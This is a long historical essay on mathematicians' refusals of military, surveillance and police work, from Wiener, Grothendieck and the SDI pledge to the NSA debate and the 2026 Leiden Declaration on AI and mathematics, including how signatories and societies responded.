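An American employee who refuses lawful work has a stronger legal case if the refusal is religious. Federal law requires most employers to accommodate religious practice unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business, and it treats some deeply held moral beliefs as religious. A lifelong pacifist could ask for a transfer from a targeting team to a medical one on these grounds. The protection probably doesn't cover someone who objects to a particular war or president, because the law does not treat political opinions as religious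 beliefs.

German courts have gone further. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of doctors whom a drug company had dismissed for refusing to help develop an anti-nausea medicine. They objected because armies might use it to keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, though dismissal could still be lawful if the company had no other work for the employee. The medicine also had an obvious civilian use, so the case is unusually close to that of a mathematician whose general-purpose work has acquired a military customer.

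Company policies can add to these rights or undermine them. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Before accepting an offer, a mathematician can ask whether a similar clause applies, whether employees may decline military projects, and whether anyone has done so and kept their job.

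## Earlier refusals by mathematicians

Several well-known mathematicians have publicly refused military work or money, and the work usually continued without them. One of them persuaded a conference to give up NATO sponsorship, and members of the American Mathematical Society voted to stop the society from helping with missile defence research. None of the larger campaigns demonstrably ended a weapons or surveillance program.

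### Wiener's letter about missiles

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how to predict an aircraft's path from imprecise observations so that gunners could aim ahead of it. Kálmán's filter, which tracking software now uses, solves a similar problem. After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers for a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947.

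In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that sharing information, which scholars customarily do with anyone who seriously asks, "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone in the United States. He knew it might seem arbitrary to censor his own ideas, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He said he did not expect to publish future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

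Wiener didn't expect to stop the project. He told the scientist to request the paper from the government, which owned it. He admitted that his protest could only be "pro forma", since anyone who tried hard enough could get the paper. He was glad it was out of print because this let him raise the moral question, and he published the letter so that other scientists could make their own decisions.

In April 1947 the socialist newspaper Labor Action published *Pure Science*, in which Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable at a time when most scientists were enjoying public esteem and higher salaries. But he thought the refusal had limited use, and that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had attacked it successfully because they were more consistent in their logic.

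American missile development continued. Wiener's main wartime report on prediction, from February 1942, came out as a book in 1949, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). Wiener did not name the paper the company wanted when he wrote his letter, but if it was this one, the company could buy it two years later. After the war, he kept away from government and industry and spent much of his time teaching the public about the dangers of new technology, according to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*.

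### Grothendieck and the army's money

Alexander Grothendieck had rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and had helped make the reputation of the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS), a small research institute near Paris. In November 1969 he learned by chance that the institute had been taking money from the French military for three years. The military attached no conditions to the money, which never exceeded about 5% of the budget according to Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant—As If Summoned from the Void*.

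Grothendieck explained his objection in a talk in Paris in December 1970, *Comment je suis devenu militant* ("How I became an activist"). Many mathematicians he knew accepted military contracts, usually American ones, while condemning the wars in Vietnam and Algeria. They said the money did not limit their independence or their opinions. Grothendieck replied that in return they lent the army their names, which made it look respectable and liberal.

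Grothendieck asked the institute to give up the money, and accounts differ on how far his colleagues agreed. Jackson, drawing on the historian David Aubin, writes that all the permanent professors had misgivings and insisted in late 1969 that the director, Léon Motchane, stop accepting it. Motchane agreed, but a few months later the budget was tight and he took a grant from the army minister. Grothendieck remembered less support. He recalled that two of his four colleagues favoured the grants in principle, one was indifferent and one was undecided. All four told the director they would rather lose the money than lose Grothendieck, but two soon went back to argue the opposite. The accounts are compatible if the professors were mainly trying to keep Grothendieck.

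Grothendieck resigned on 25 May 1970 and wrote that he would have no scientific relations with the institute until it gave up military money. He urged the other professors to resign with him, but none did, including Pierre Deligne, whom the institute had hired less than a year earlier largely on his recommendation. Grothendieck believed that he would certainly have won if his colleagues had backed him fully. Nobody can test this, but the director, who was willing to lose his most famous professor, might not have risked losing all of them.

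Grothendieck also had reasons to leave besides the money. Jackson reports in *The IHÉS at Forty* (1999) that Grothendieck's friend Pierre Cartier thought he had come to see the institute as a golden cage. The physicist David Ruelle suspected that Grothendieck had realised he would never finish his enormous mathematical project. Motchane therefore could not be sure that giving up the grant would keep Grothendieck there for long.

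A smaller protest by Grothendieck succeeded, and it is the clearest case of a mathematician's refusal changing a decision about military money. A colleague showed him a poster for a conference at which he was the main speaker, and pointed out that NATO was a sponsor. Grothendieck did not know what NATO was, but once he found out, he wrote to the organisers, who turned down NATO's money and kept him as a speaker, as Jackson recounts.

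Grothendieck had less success recruiting others. In July 1970 he helped found Survivre, a group that opposed military research and environmental destruction and called for boycotts of institutions that took military funds. It had 25 members when its first newsletter appeared in August. Almost 3,000 people attended the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice that September, and he handed out hundreds of brochures there. *Chapter 5. After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, part of a biography of Grothendieck, reports that this brought in four new members and 1,300 francs in donations.

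In a lecture at the same congress, the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin mentioned one aircraft pursuing another as an application. Grothendieck went up to the podium afterwards and asked whether it would be better to give up research with military uses, however interesting the theory. Pontryagin eventually answered that all mathematics could serve military purposes, so researchers could not concern themselves with applications. The audience had already applauded him. Survivre faded after Grothendieck moved away from Paris in 1973.

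Grothendieck later said he was glad to have lost the dispute with the institute. When a settlement seemed close, he had been ready to return entirely to mathematics, and only the shock of leaving made him an activist. If he had won quickly, one small grant would probably have ended, and he would probably have lost interest in the issue.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars by critics, a program to defend against nuclear missiles. Its managers began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985. They soon had about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic response as "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University responded with petitions that grew into a national pledge.

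The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They considered the program ill conceived and dangerous. They also argued that anyone who took part would lend it a university's name just when its managers needed prestigious institutions to win more money from Congress. They therefore aimed to deny the program respectability as well as labour, and to persuade Congress and the public to reject it.

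At some universities, many mathematicians signed the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reports that by October 1985, 60% of Princeton's mathematics faculty and 75% of its physics faculty opposed the program, and majorities of both had signed. The pledge had 6,500 signatures nationally in May 1986. John Kogut, who had started the Illinois petition with Michael Weissman, reports in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the total later reached nearly 7,000, from more than 110 university departments, and included nearly 60% of the faculty at the 20 leading physics departments. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reports that more than 500 scientists in Britain made a similar promise.

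Some opponents of the boycott also disliked the program. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, expressed deep concerns about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Some campaigners at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus. A university vice-president told Physics Today that they dropped the idea because, he believed, they had realized it would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. The pledge avoided most of this problem because it bound only its signers.

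Others defended the program itself. In *A Disquieting Refusal*, published in the Harvard student newspaper, Nolan (1985) found it ironic that scientists called missile defence unfeasible when their profession had put a man on the moon. This argument was weak because missile defence, unlike a moon landing, faces an opponent who can try to evade it. A group led by the physicist Frederick Seitz argued that it was unscientific to reject the idea so early and morally sensible to defend people from nuclear attack. Physics Today reported that about 90 scientists had joined the group.

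Because a petition doesn't show what non-signers think, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, paid a polling company to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists opposed the program by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986), so the signatories held the majority view.

In *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the Los Angeles Times reported that both supporters and critics of the program thought the pledge was unlikely to do it serious damage, although critics hoped it would slow funding. Defence companies and government laboratories did most of the work, and their employees had not signed. Congress did give the program less than Reagan asked for, but it also had budget deficits and arms control treaties to consider. The program continued until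 1993, when the Clinton administration reorganised it after the end of the Cold War.

### The American Mathematical Society's vote

The argument over SDI led American mathematicians to debate military funding in general. They had already been divided over it during the Vietnam War, when 400 of them paid for an advertisement in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* opposing "putting mathematics in the service of this cruel war", according to Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*. The advertisement did not commit the Society to anything.

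William Thurston, a Princeton geometer who had won the Fields Medal, made the most detailed case for action. The federal budget for mathematics research was about 1/5,000 of the military budget, or roughly the price of one fighter plane. Some colleagues concluded that taking the money merely diverted a little of it from bombs to better uses. Thurston (1987), in *Military Funding in Mathematics*, replied that the amount was small because the military was buying prestige and access to mathematicians' ways of thinking, rather than theorems. He called such grants "like a portion of the military advertising budget". The head of SDI's university research office had likewise said that his office was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that the name of a researcher at MIT helped.

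Thurston also described how one person's grant could take away another person's choice. If a mathematics department shares a large military grant among all its graduate students, those who object must accept the money or leave. If it gives the money only to the students of the professors who won the grant, the objectors probably end up with less support. A computer bought with the grant creates the same problem. Thurston declined military money himself, although he needed funds for computing, and said that more than one person had criticised him for this on ethical grounds.

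*Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (1987), by Browder, Chandra and colleagues, presents the opposing arguments in an edited transcript of a debate at Berkeley in August 1986. William Browder, a Princeton topologist, pointed out that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder, was turning away productive mathematicians and was unlikely to get a large budget increase, while military agencies gave more generous grants with fewer restrictions. He advised mathematicians to "take it" if these agencies would fund the research they wanted to do without conditions. He argued that someone who disapproved of most military spending should be pleased to see some of it spent well. Jagdish Chandra, who ran mathematics funding at the US Army's research office, added that nobody had to apply and that his office chose projects for their quality.

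Michael Shub, who refused to apply for military grants, feared that mathematics would follow computer science, where the military share of federal research funding had risen from 30% in 1976 to 53% in 1985. The fear was reasonable, but his figures showed a smaller shift in mathematics. Military support had grown from $23.3 million in 1982 to an estimated $42.4 million in 1986, but civilian support had grown too, so the military share rose only from 38% to 41%.

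Morris Hirsch of Berkeley agreed with Shub about the danger but doubted that individual refusal would help. He warned that if objectors turned down the money, many of them would "never be heard of again" in the debate, while colleagues with bigger grants and better computers shaped the subject. He wanted mathematical societies to lobby for civilian funding instead.

The American Mathematical Society's Science Policy Committee tried to find a compromise. The Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) contain a motion acknowledging that many scientists lacked confidence in SDI, while promising not to discourage members from any federally funded research. Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds* reports that, after heated debate at a meeting that month, the Society decided to put five motions to a postal vote of its 20,000 members.

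Two of the motions covered the conduct of the Society and its representatives, but did not stop individual members from taking military grants. Under Motion I, the Society would "lend no support to the Star Wars program", and its representatives would neither seek SDI money nor put researchers in touch with agencies that granted it. Under Motion II, the representatives were asked to work towards a larger non-military share of mathematics funding and more research funding overall.

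Members approved all five motions. The American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) record 7,075 ballots, cast by about 35% of the membership. Motion I passed by 57% to 33%, with 10% abstaining; its 4,034 votes in favor came from about a fifth of all members. Motion II passed by 74% to 19%.

Three years later the council of the American Mathematical Society asked what had changed, and the *Minutes of the Council* (1991) record the officers' answers. One of the two reports came from Browder, who had since served as the Society's president and so had to carry out a policy close to the opposite of what he had advised. He wrote that Motion I was simple because it "called for inaction", and that the officers had taken no action. The executive director confirmed that nobody representing the Society had sought SDI money or acted as a go-between.

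Motion II was much harder to carry out. Browder and his colleagues pressed the NSF to spend more on mathematics and joined a coalition that lobbied Congress for it. But separate congressional committees set the civilian and military budgets, and a 1990 budget agreement barred moving defence savings to civilian programs for several years. An alliance hoped to redirect money after the Cold War, but it stalled when the Gulf crisis began. Neither report shows that the military share fell.

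Browder reported that military program officers were noticeably cold after the vote, because they felt that the members had rejected their work. Many members, most of whom also belonged to the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, resigned from the Society in protest. Senior NSF officials were baffled, because mathematicians seemed to be turning away military help and expecting the NSF to carry the burden alone.

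### The National Security Agency after Snowden

Edward Snowden's 2013 leak also divided mathematicians over the NSA. The agency is said to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it recruits them at universities and conferences. Many therefore had to consider an employer they knew personally.

One disclosure concerned mathematics itself. The NSA had promoted a standard way of producing the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs, called Dual_EC_DRBG. A simplified version uses remainders after division by 23:

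- Everyone uses the same two public constants, 5 and 10.
- A computer's secret number is 7. It publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17.
- Its next secret number is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14.

An outsider who sees 17 should not be able to work out 14. But whoever chose the constants may know that 5³ leaves remainder 10 when divided by 23. They can then cube 17, divide by 23 to get the remainder 14, and predict every later number. The real generator used points on an elliptic curve and far larger numbers, so outsiders could not find the hidden relation by trial and error. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew it.

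Alexander Beilinson, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, called on the American Mathematical Society to cut all ties with the National Security Agency (NSA). *Severing Ties with the NSA* (Leinster, 2013) discusses his letter to the *Notices*. Beilinson also wanted work for the NSA to become "socially unacceptable", as work for the KGB had been for many people in the Soviet Union. Other mathematicians asked the organisers of the largest annual mathematics conference in the United States to cancel the NSA's recruiting booth.

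Tom Leinster, a mathematician in Edinburgh, extended the argument to GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Boing Boing's *Mathematicians refuse to work* (2014) summarises an article in which he set out several degrees of refusal. Mathematicians could decline to work for the agencies, heads of department could refuse staff leave to do so, and national societies could reject the agencies' job advertisements or even expel members who worked for them. He wrote that mathematicians should at least talk about the issue.

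These steps affect other people to very different degrees. A mathematician who turns down a summer at GCHQ gives up only her own work there. A head of department who refuses leave decides for someone else, and a society that expels members punishes them for lawful employment. These stronger measures would therefore have met the same objection about academic freedom as a campus ban on SDI research.

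The *Notices* hosted a discussion at the suggestion of Michael Harris, who later helped write the Leiden Declaration. One correspondent, Roger Schlafly, called mathematicians' reaction "overwrought". Leinster (2015), in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA*, answered that in 2011 the NSA had explicitly stated a goal of universal surveillance.

The same issue carried a defence by Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research. He called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the random number generator after outside researchers pointed out the possible back door. The cryptographers Matthew Green, Ethan Heilman and Bruce Schneier replied in a letter headed "Misleading mathematicians". According to *More on the AMS and NSA* (2015), their main point was that Wertheimer never denied that the NSA had created a back door.

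A mathematician who spoke anonymously for South China Morning Post's *The numbers game* gave a more personal defence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he felt "morally obligated" to use his ability if it could help prevent another one. Recruiters also offered him hard and interesting puzzles. His first reason is close to Keith Devlin's, and Beilinson's comparison with the KGB is unlikely to persuade someone who joined for that reason.

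The Society did not cut its ties to the NSA. An article in Science, quoted in Slashdot's *Mathematicians Uncomfortable With Ties To NSA, But Not Pulling Back*, reported that "no action was taken". David Vogan, the Society's president during much of the debate, described a meeting with one of its governing committees as "terrible" because the committee's members had little interest in a public statement about the NSA's ethics, let alone a break with the agency. He thought most ordinary members felt the same. *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians* (Korman and Tong, 2016) called the profession's response "largely uninvolved".

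Criticism of the random number generator had a clearer outcome. In 2014, the US standards agency removed the generator from its draft recommendations after public comments about the possible weakness. The critics had to understand the mathematics and explain it in public, but they did not have to refuse any work.

### The boycott of police work

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a group of American mathematicians wrote a letter to the *Notices*, dated 15 June 2020, asking their colleagues to stop working with police departments. According to a news report that Portside reposted, they focused on predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Linder reports in *Why Hundreds of Mathematicians Are Boycotting Predictive Policing* that more than 1,500 other researchers had joined the boycott by July.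 The *Notices* published the letter that October as *Boycott collaboration with police* (Aougab, 2020).

The organisers objected on both political and mathematical grounds. They argued that American police treat people of different races unequally, and that software gives this unequal treatment an undeserved scientific appearance. They also warned of feedback loops, in which the forecasts create the evidence that seems to confirm them.

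In a simple example of such a loop, two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends a patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds one more there. After 30 days the records show 41 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. The first district now appears to have four times as much crime as the second, but only because the patrol went there every day.

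This problem is worst for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, and smaller for burglaries, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are. A mathematician could also adjust the forecast to account for the number of patrols in each district. That is an argument against a complete boycott, which would remove the people best able to find and repair such faults. The organisers' political objection would remain, because even accurate software would give more power to departments they did not trust to use it fairly.

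The *Notices* printed three other letters alongside the call. One was by Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin, according to the Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020), a guest post on the Society's blog supporting the boycott. Rudin's own research is an example of an alternative to refusal. She had worked with police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on software for finding linked burglaries, and she argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models simple enough for people to inspect.

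Younger mathematicians tried to turn the boycott into institutional policy. In *Letter to AWM from student chapters*, student chapter leaders wanted the Association for Women in Mathematics to condemn predictive policing publicly and promote the boycott. They also demanded that it withhold an award from a particular mathematician. This demand made the campaign more personal than the SDI pledge, which asked scientists to refuse money but did not oppose awards to colleagues.

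Any effect of the letter on the police is hard to find. Los Angeles had already dropped PredPol, one of the best-known predictive policing programs, in April 2020, citing its budget. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing later in June, but its police chief had suspended the software in 2017.

The Just Mathematics Collective later turned to the NSA and renewed the demand that mathematicians stop cooperating with it. The debate had by then gone on for seven years since Beilinson's letter, and the agency was still hiring mathematicians.

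### What made a difference

The table compares the cases by how specific the target was, whether people refused together, and whether they controlled something hard to replace.

| Case | Specific target | Collective | Hard to replace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947 | One paper | No | No, the government had copies | Missile work continued |
| Grothendieck and his institute, 1970 | One source of money | No, colleagues stayed | Yes, his reputation | The institute took the grant and he left |
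| Grothendieck and the conference | One sponsor | No | Yes, he was the main speaker | The organisers refused NATO's money |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | One program | Yes, nearly 7,000 people | Partly, mainly their prestige | The program continued |
| Motion I, 1988 | One program | Yes, by vote | Yes, the Society's own help | The Society gave no help |
| Motion II, 1988 | A share of all funding | Yes, by vote | No, Congress set the budgets | More lobbying, but no clear shift |
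| Calls to cut ties with the NSA, from 2013 | One agency, but every tie | Only loosely | Partly, skilled recruits | The Society took no action |
| Police boycott, 2020 | One kind of employer | Yes, over 1,500 people | Unclear, few signatories are known to have done police work | No demonstrated effect |

When a refusal named a specific target, others could check whether people had kept their promise. The Society's officers could report in a sentence that they had not helped SDI, but they needed pages to describe their efforts under the vaguer Motion II. Wiener and the SDI signatories also refused specific work, but their refusals did not stop it.

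How many people objected mattered less than who they were. Nearly 7,000 scientists could not halt a program that mostly employed other people, while one speaker could change a conference's funding. Grothendieck's two disputes make a useful comparison because he raised the same objection in both. The conference organisers needed him and could manage without NATO. Motchane also wanted to keep him, but had an institute to pay for and regarded its finances as his own business. Being hard to replace seems to work only when the other side can give in without much loss, although two cases are thin evidence for a rule.

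The two clear successes were small, and neither deprived an army of anything it badly needed. The conference organisers gave up one sponsor, and the Society controlled only what its own representatives did.

Like the SDI pledge, the Leiden Declaration has thousands of signatories, but they support a general request to withdraw from harmful work, whereas the SDI signatories promised to refuse money from one named office. The Declaration's targets include all warfare and are even broader than Beilinson's. Like the Society's 1988 motions, its ethics recommendation leaves each member free to decide which grants to take. Unlike Motion I, the recommendation gives no organisation a specific instruction about military work, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it without taking on such a duty.

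Some of the mathematicians the Declaration addresses would be hard to replace as reviewers. AI companies want respected mathematicians to evaluate their models' proofs, much as SDI's managers wanted a name from MIT to show to Congress. The Declaration warns against misleading publicity but does not ask mathematicians to withhold their reviews from companies with military contracts. A mathematical society could go further, without telling any member where to work, by adopting a version of Motion I and instructing its officers not to seek money from, or recruit reviewers for, companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models.

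## How mathematicians have responded to the call

Few signatories of the Leiden Declaration have commented publicly on its passages about war and surveillance, and those who have were in favour. Most of the discussion since June 2026 has concerned proof, credit and the power of AI companies. Four organisations had endorsed the text by late November, but none of their statements on the Declaration's website mentions military work or gives officers an instruction like the American Mathematical Society's Motion I.

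### What signatories wrote

Since a signature covers the whole text, the optional comments are a better guide than the total to support for the ethics recommendation.

In early December 2026, the Leiden Declaration's list had about 45 pages of 100 names each. Excluding repeats, 21 of these pages, in versions dated from September to 4 December, contain nearly 2,000 entries and 184 comments. Five of the comments, less than 3%, name war, weapons or surveillance as a harm. The 21 pages include the newest one on 4 December but are not a random sample.

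Jennifer Duncan's comment is the closest to the Declaration's warning about complicity. Duncan writes that the use and development of AI make mathematicians "complicit in a multitude of forms of violence", such as plagiarism, the use of people's images without consent, surveillance capitalism and automated drone warfare. This is a very broad use of "violence", since plagiarism is much less serious than drone warfare. "Surveillance capitalism" usually means companies collecting data for profit, whereas the Declaration's concern about mass surveillance includes government programs. Duncan proposes criticism as the remedy, arguing that people trained to understand these technologies have a social duty to examine their effects outside academic mathematics.

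Ty Easley, a PhD student at Washington University in St. Louis, signed the Leiden Declaration with advice about choosing tools. Easley argues that, besides considering what their own results might lead to, mathematicians have a moral duty to weigh a language model's treatment of other people's data, its environmental harm and its potential for "political and/or military weaponization" before using it. This is more specific than the drafters' advice on tools, which does not mention military use. Easley also thinks mathematicians are often reluctant to take on such responsibilities and poorly equipped for them.

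The comment closest to the ethics recommendation comes from Juan José Gómez Vázquez of the University of Guadalajara, who signed the Leiden Declaration with five principles of his own, written in Spanish. In the fourth, he asks mathematicians to evaluate the social and political consequences of working with the technology industry and to avoid contributing to applications that promote war, oppression or mass surveillance. Avoiding such work from the start is arguably easier than withdrawing later, because nobody yet depends on the project.

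José Enrique Rangel Ramírez, who signed the Leiden Declaration on behalf of a Mexican cybersecurity company, supports its demand that people evaluate the ethical consequences of these technologies. He mentions mass surveillance and the weakening of democracy, but not warfare. Tom Brown of Simon Fraser University, another signatory, predicts that governments will direct their major AI investments toward surveillance and warfare, but he doesn't say what mathematicians should do about it.

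None of the five reports having left a project, or promises to leave one.

A looser rule would add a few comments about danger to people in general. One signatory fears that some people would wield AI "as a weapon", which could be a figure of speech, and another wants ethical principles that protect humanity and life. The total would still be far below the number of comments about companies. In at least 20 of the 184 comments, signatories object to the power, motives or methods of the technology industry. Joshua Susskind, a scientist at Apple, signed the Leiden Declaration with a warning about letting corporations make all the decisions and do all the research behind closed doors. Signatories who worry about society beyond mathematics seem to think first of who will own the technology.

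#### How to read the silence

People whose comments leave out war may still support the ethics recommendation. Dozens of the comments are a single line of approval, and more than 90% of the people on these pages left no comment. The figures measure what people thought to mention, which is different from what they would support if asked. A poll could settle the matter, as the telephone survey of physicists did during the dispute over missile defence.

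The lack of objections to the ethics recommendation in these 184 comments is slightly more informative, because signatories felt free to disagree with other parts of the text. Delio Mugnolo, a mathematician in Hagen, signed the Leiden Declaration but called its emphasis on merit and peer review partly debatable. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed but thought it already unrealistic to allow only human authors. Williamson was also the only commenter to cite the ethics recommendation by number and applaud it. Still, people who strongly disliked the passage on warfare probably would not have signed, and the clearest criticism of it came from outside the list, in David Bachman's newsletter, profbachman.

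Some signatories work for the military or the defence industry. Tavian Broadhead, a cybersecurity manager at US Army Cyber Command, signed the Leiden Declaration but said the pledge was not on the command's behalf. Broadhead wants AI to be closely monitored and regulated, and compares the task to preventing nuclear war. The danger Broadhead describes is the accidental creation of "the planet's next dominant force", not the military use of AI. A senior engineer at QinetiQ, a British defence company, and a mathematician at the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School also signed, but neither left a comment. They may see their own work as justified defence, or they may have signed because of other parts of the text. Either way, their signatures show that people who do military work do not necessarily think the Declaration condemns their jobs.

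### Refusals and strikes

Some signatories refuse to use AI, rather than refusing military or surveillance work. Roland Miyamoto, a mathematician in Oldenburg, has never used AI and doesn't want to start, partly for ethical reasons. Nolwenn Le Quellec, a PhD student at Université Gustave Eiffel, argues at more length for rejecting AI altogether because of its environmental impact, the exploitation of the workers who label its training data, and the taking of data without consent. Le Quellec adds that mathematicians bear some responsibility because some of them help to develop AI. Shiyu Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher at Westlake University, promised when signing never to submit a paper whose ideas came from AI.

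These commitments would have little effect on a military customer, though they are real and people could check at least the last one. A mathematician who stops using a model deprives its developer of one subscription, and someone who writes every proof by hand may still publish it where developers can train on it.

John Goodrick of the Universidad de los Andes discusses a refusal that might matter more to companies, a "math strike". In a comment on the Leiden Declaration, he points out that mathematicians who digest an AI system's proof and explain it in public may be working without pay for the company behind it. In principle they could organise to withhold that work. Goodrick thinks an effective strike is a remote prospect, because mathematicians will always want to understand arguments and explain them to others.

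Goodrick's target is profit, but mathematicians could also strike against companies with military contracts. Such a strike would face the same problem that ended many earlier boycotts, because anyone who reads a company's proof and enjoys explaining it can replace the strikers. Mathematicians might find it easier to refuse private services, such as checking a proof before a company announces it, than to stop discussing a result that is already public.

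Other signatories want to go further than the Declaration but are less specific about how. Josué Tonelli-Cueto of CUNEF Universidad calls the signatures a first step towards "more radical actions" but doesn't name any. Denis Bonheure of the Université Libre de Bruxelles wants further declarations on prizes and financial support from AI companies and other large technology firms. His concern resembles Thurston's and Grothendieck's objections to military grants, because all three worry about what a sponsor gains by being associated with mathematics.

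Juergen Klenk, a mathematician and retired partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, prefers engagement to refusal. He argues that companies are potential partners who may want guidance on the ethical use of their products, and that mathematicians should endorse those that share their values and try to change the rest. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives this some support, because developers differed in which military uses they would accept. But mathematicians would need criteria for endorsing a company, and the Declaration doesn't specify which military uses should count against one.

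### The endorsing organisations

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* encourages professional bodies to endorse it and to add provisions that suit their own values, priorities and governance. A society could, for example, define harmful work for its members or promise to support members who withdraw from it.

The four endorsements displayed on the website in late November contain no such provision:

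- Ulrike Tillmann, vice president of the International Mathematical Union, writes that AI raises questions "that cannot be left unexamined". She asks that human judgment, fair and transparent practices and shared values guide research.
- Jan van Neerven, president of the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, embraces the Declaration's values wholeheartedly and hopes that AI will deepen understanding and help the next generation of mathematicians.
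- The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of formal proofs in Lean, calls the text a timely wake-up call and a starting point for discussion.
- The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University calls it an important first step. In its announcement of 24 July, it describes the recommendations as "intentionally modest" and hopes they will lead to policies that benefit both the profession and society.

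None of the four mentions war, surveillance or withdrawal. ICARM comes closest by referring to society, and its full announcement may go further, since the website shows a shortened version. When ICARM used the word "modest", it was probably thinking mainly of the recommendations on research practice. The word fits a request to disclose software in a paper better than a request to withdraw from harmful work, which could lead to someone losing their job.

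The Mathlib Initiative's silence is perhaps the most notable, because AI developers train on the kind of formal library it supports. It could do little about existing proofs, since contributors cannot revoke the licence. But it could help volunteers make the evaluation the Declaration asks for by telling them plainly that companies with military customers may use their work.

Leaders of other societies have signed the Leiden Declaration through its list of individual signatories. Bakytzhan Zhumagulov, president of the Kazakhstan Mathematical Society, included a statement on the society's behalf. He praises the declaration's attention to rigour, integrity and the responsibility of scholars, and welcomes AI as a way to strengthen every country's intellectual potential. Gianluigi Rozza, president of the Italian Society for Applied and Industrial Mathematics, offers full support in one sentence.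 Neither mentions war, although applied mathematicians are more likely than most to be offered defence work.

Societies have reason to be cautious, because their members disagree about military work and many people resigned from the American Mathematical Society after its votes in 1988. Praising human understanding in general terms does not risk losing members in this way. The endorsements therefore show that these organisations were willing to be associated with a text that condemns harmful work, but not that they have a position on which work is harmful.

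### Why Timothy Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who took part in the Leiden workshop, explains in his July 2026 blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* why he did not sign the Declaration. He is glad it exists and has no concrete disagreement with most of it, but he finds that several passages express more confidence than he has.

Gowers agrees with almost all of the eleven recommendations to individuals, but he doubts the one that asks mathematicians to affirm that authorship is human. He cites the unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved. The model drew on difficult mathematics that people had created, and people explained the proof very well, but no human has received credit for the solution, and Gowers thinks none should. He most fears that people will lose the motivation to become experts, leaving a vast literature that nobody understands.

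Gowers implicitly accepts the ethics recommendation but does not discuss it. He goes straight from the five numbered threats to the recommendations, skipping the paragraph on warfare and complicity between them. Another weakness of the signature total is that it leaves out Gowers, who apparently agrees that mathematicians should withdraw from harmful work but has doubts about authorship.

Gowers also comments on the proposal that publishing agreements should let authors keep their papers out of training data. He points out that mathematicians now share almost all their work online as preprints before a journal publishes it. An opt-out in a journal's contract would therefore protect very few papers. If he is right, a mathematician who wanted to keep new results from a military supplier would also have to stop posting preprints, which would cut off colleagues' access.

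Gowers also asks what right a developer violates by training on an article, since authors are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers. He can imagine someone objecting because a model's mathematical ability might transfer to "much more dangerous reasoning ability". This is close to the Declaration's argument about general-purpose models, but Gowers doesn't present it as his own view. He says the issue is more complicated than the recommendation suggests.

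He also doubts that technology companies could use their money to persuade mathematicians that dull results are important. In his experience, mathematicians usually point out what a system still cannot do, and the company takes this as a challenge. This gives mathematicians some influence, but of a strange kind for anybody worried about military use, because it encourages developers to build more capable systems without giving mathematicians a say in who buys them.

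### How the authors and the press presented it

Press attention to the ethics passage was uneven, with The Next Web giving it the most. It described the section addressed to AI companies as the Declaration's most provocative, quoted the sentence about models sold for warfare and mass surveillance, and called the intersection of AI research and military applications one of the defining tensions of 2026.

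Other outlets focused on secrecy and publicity. Scientific American reported Jim Portegies's complaint that companies keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods. Mind Matters quoted an AFP article in which Michael Harris said the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death".

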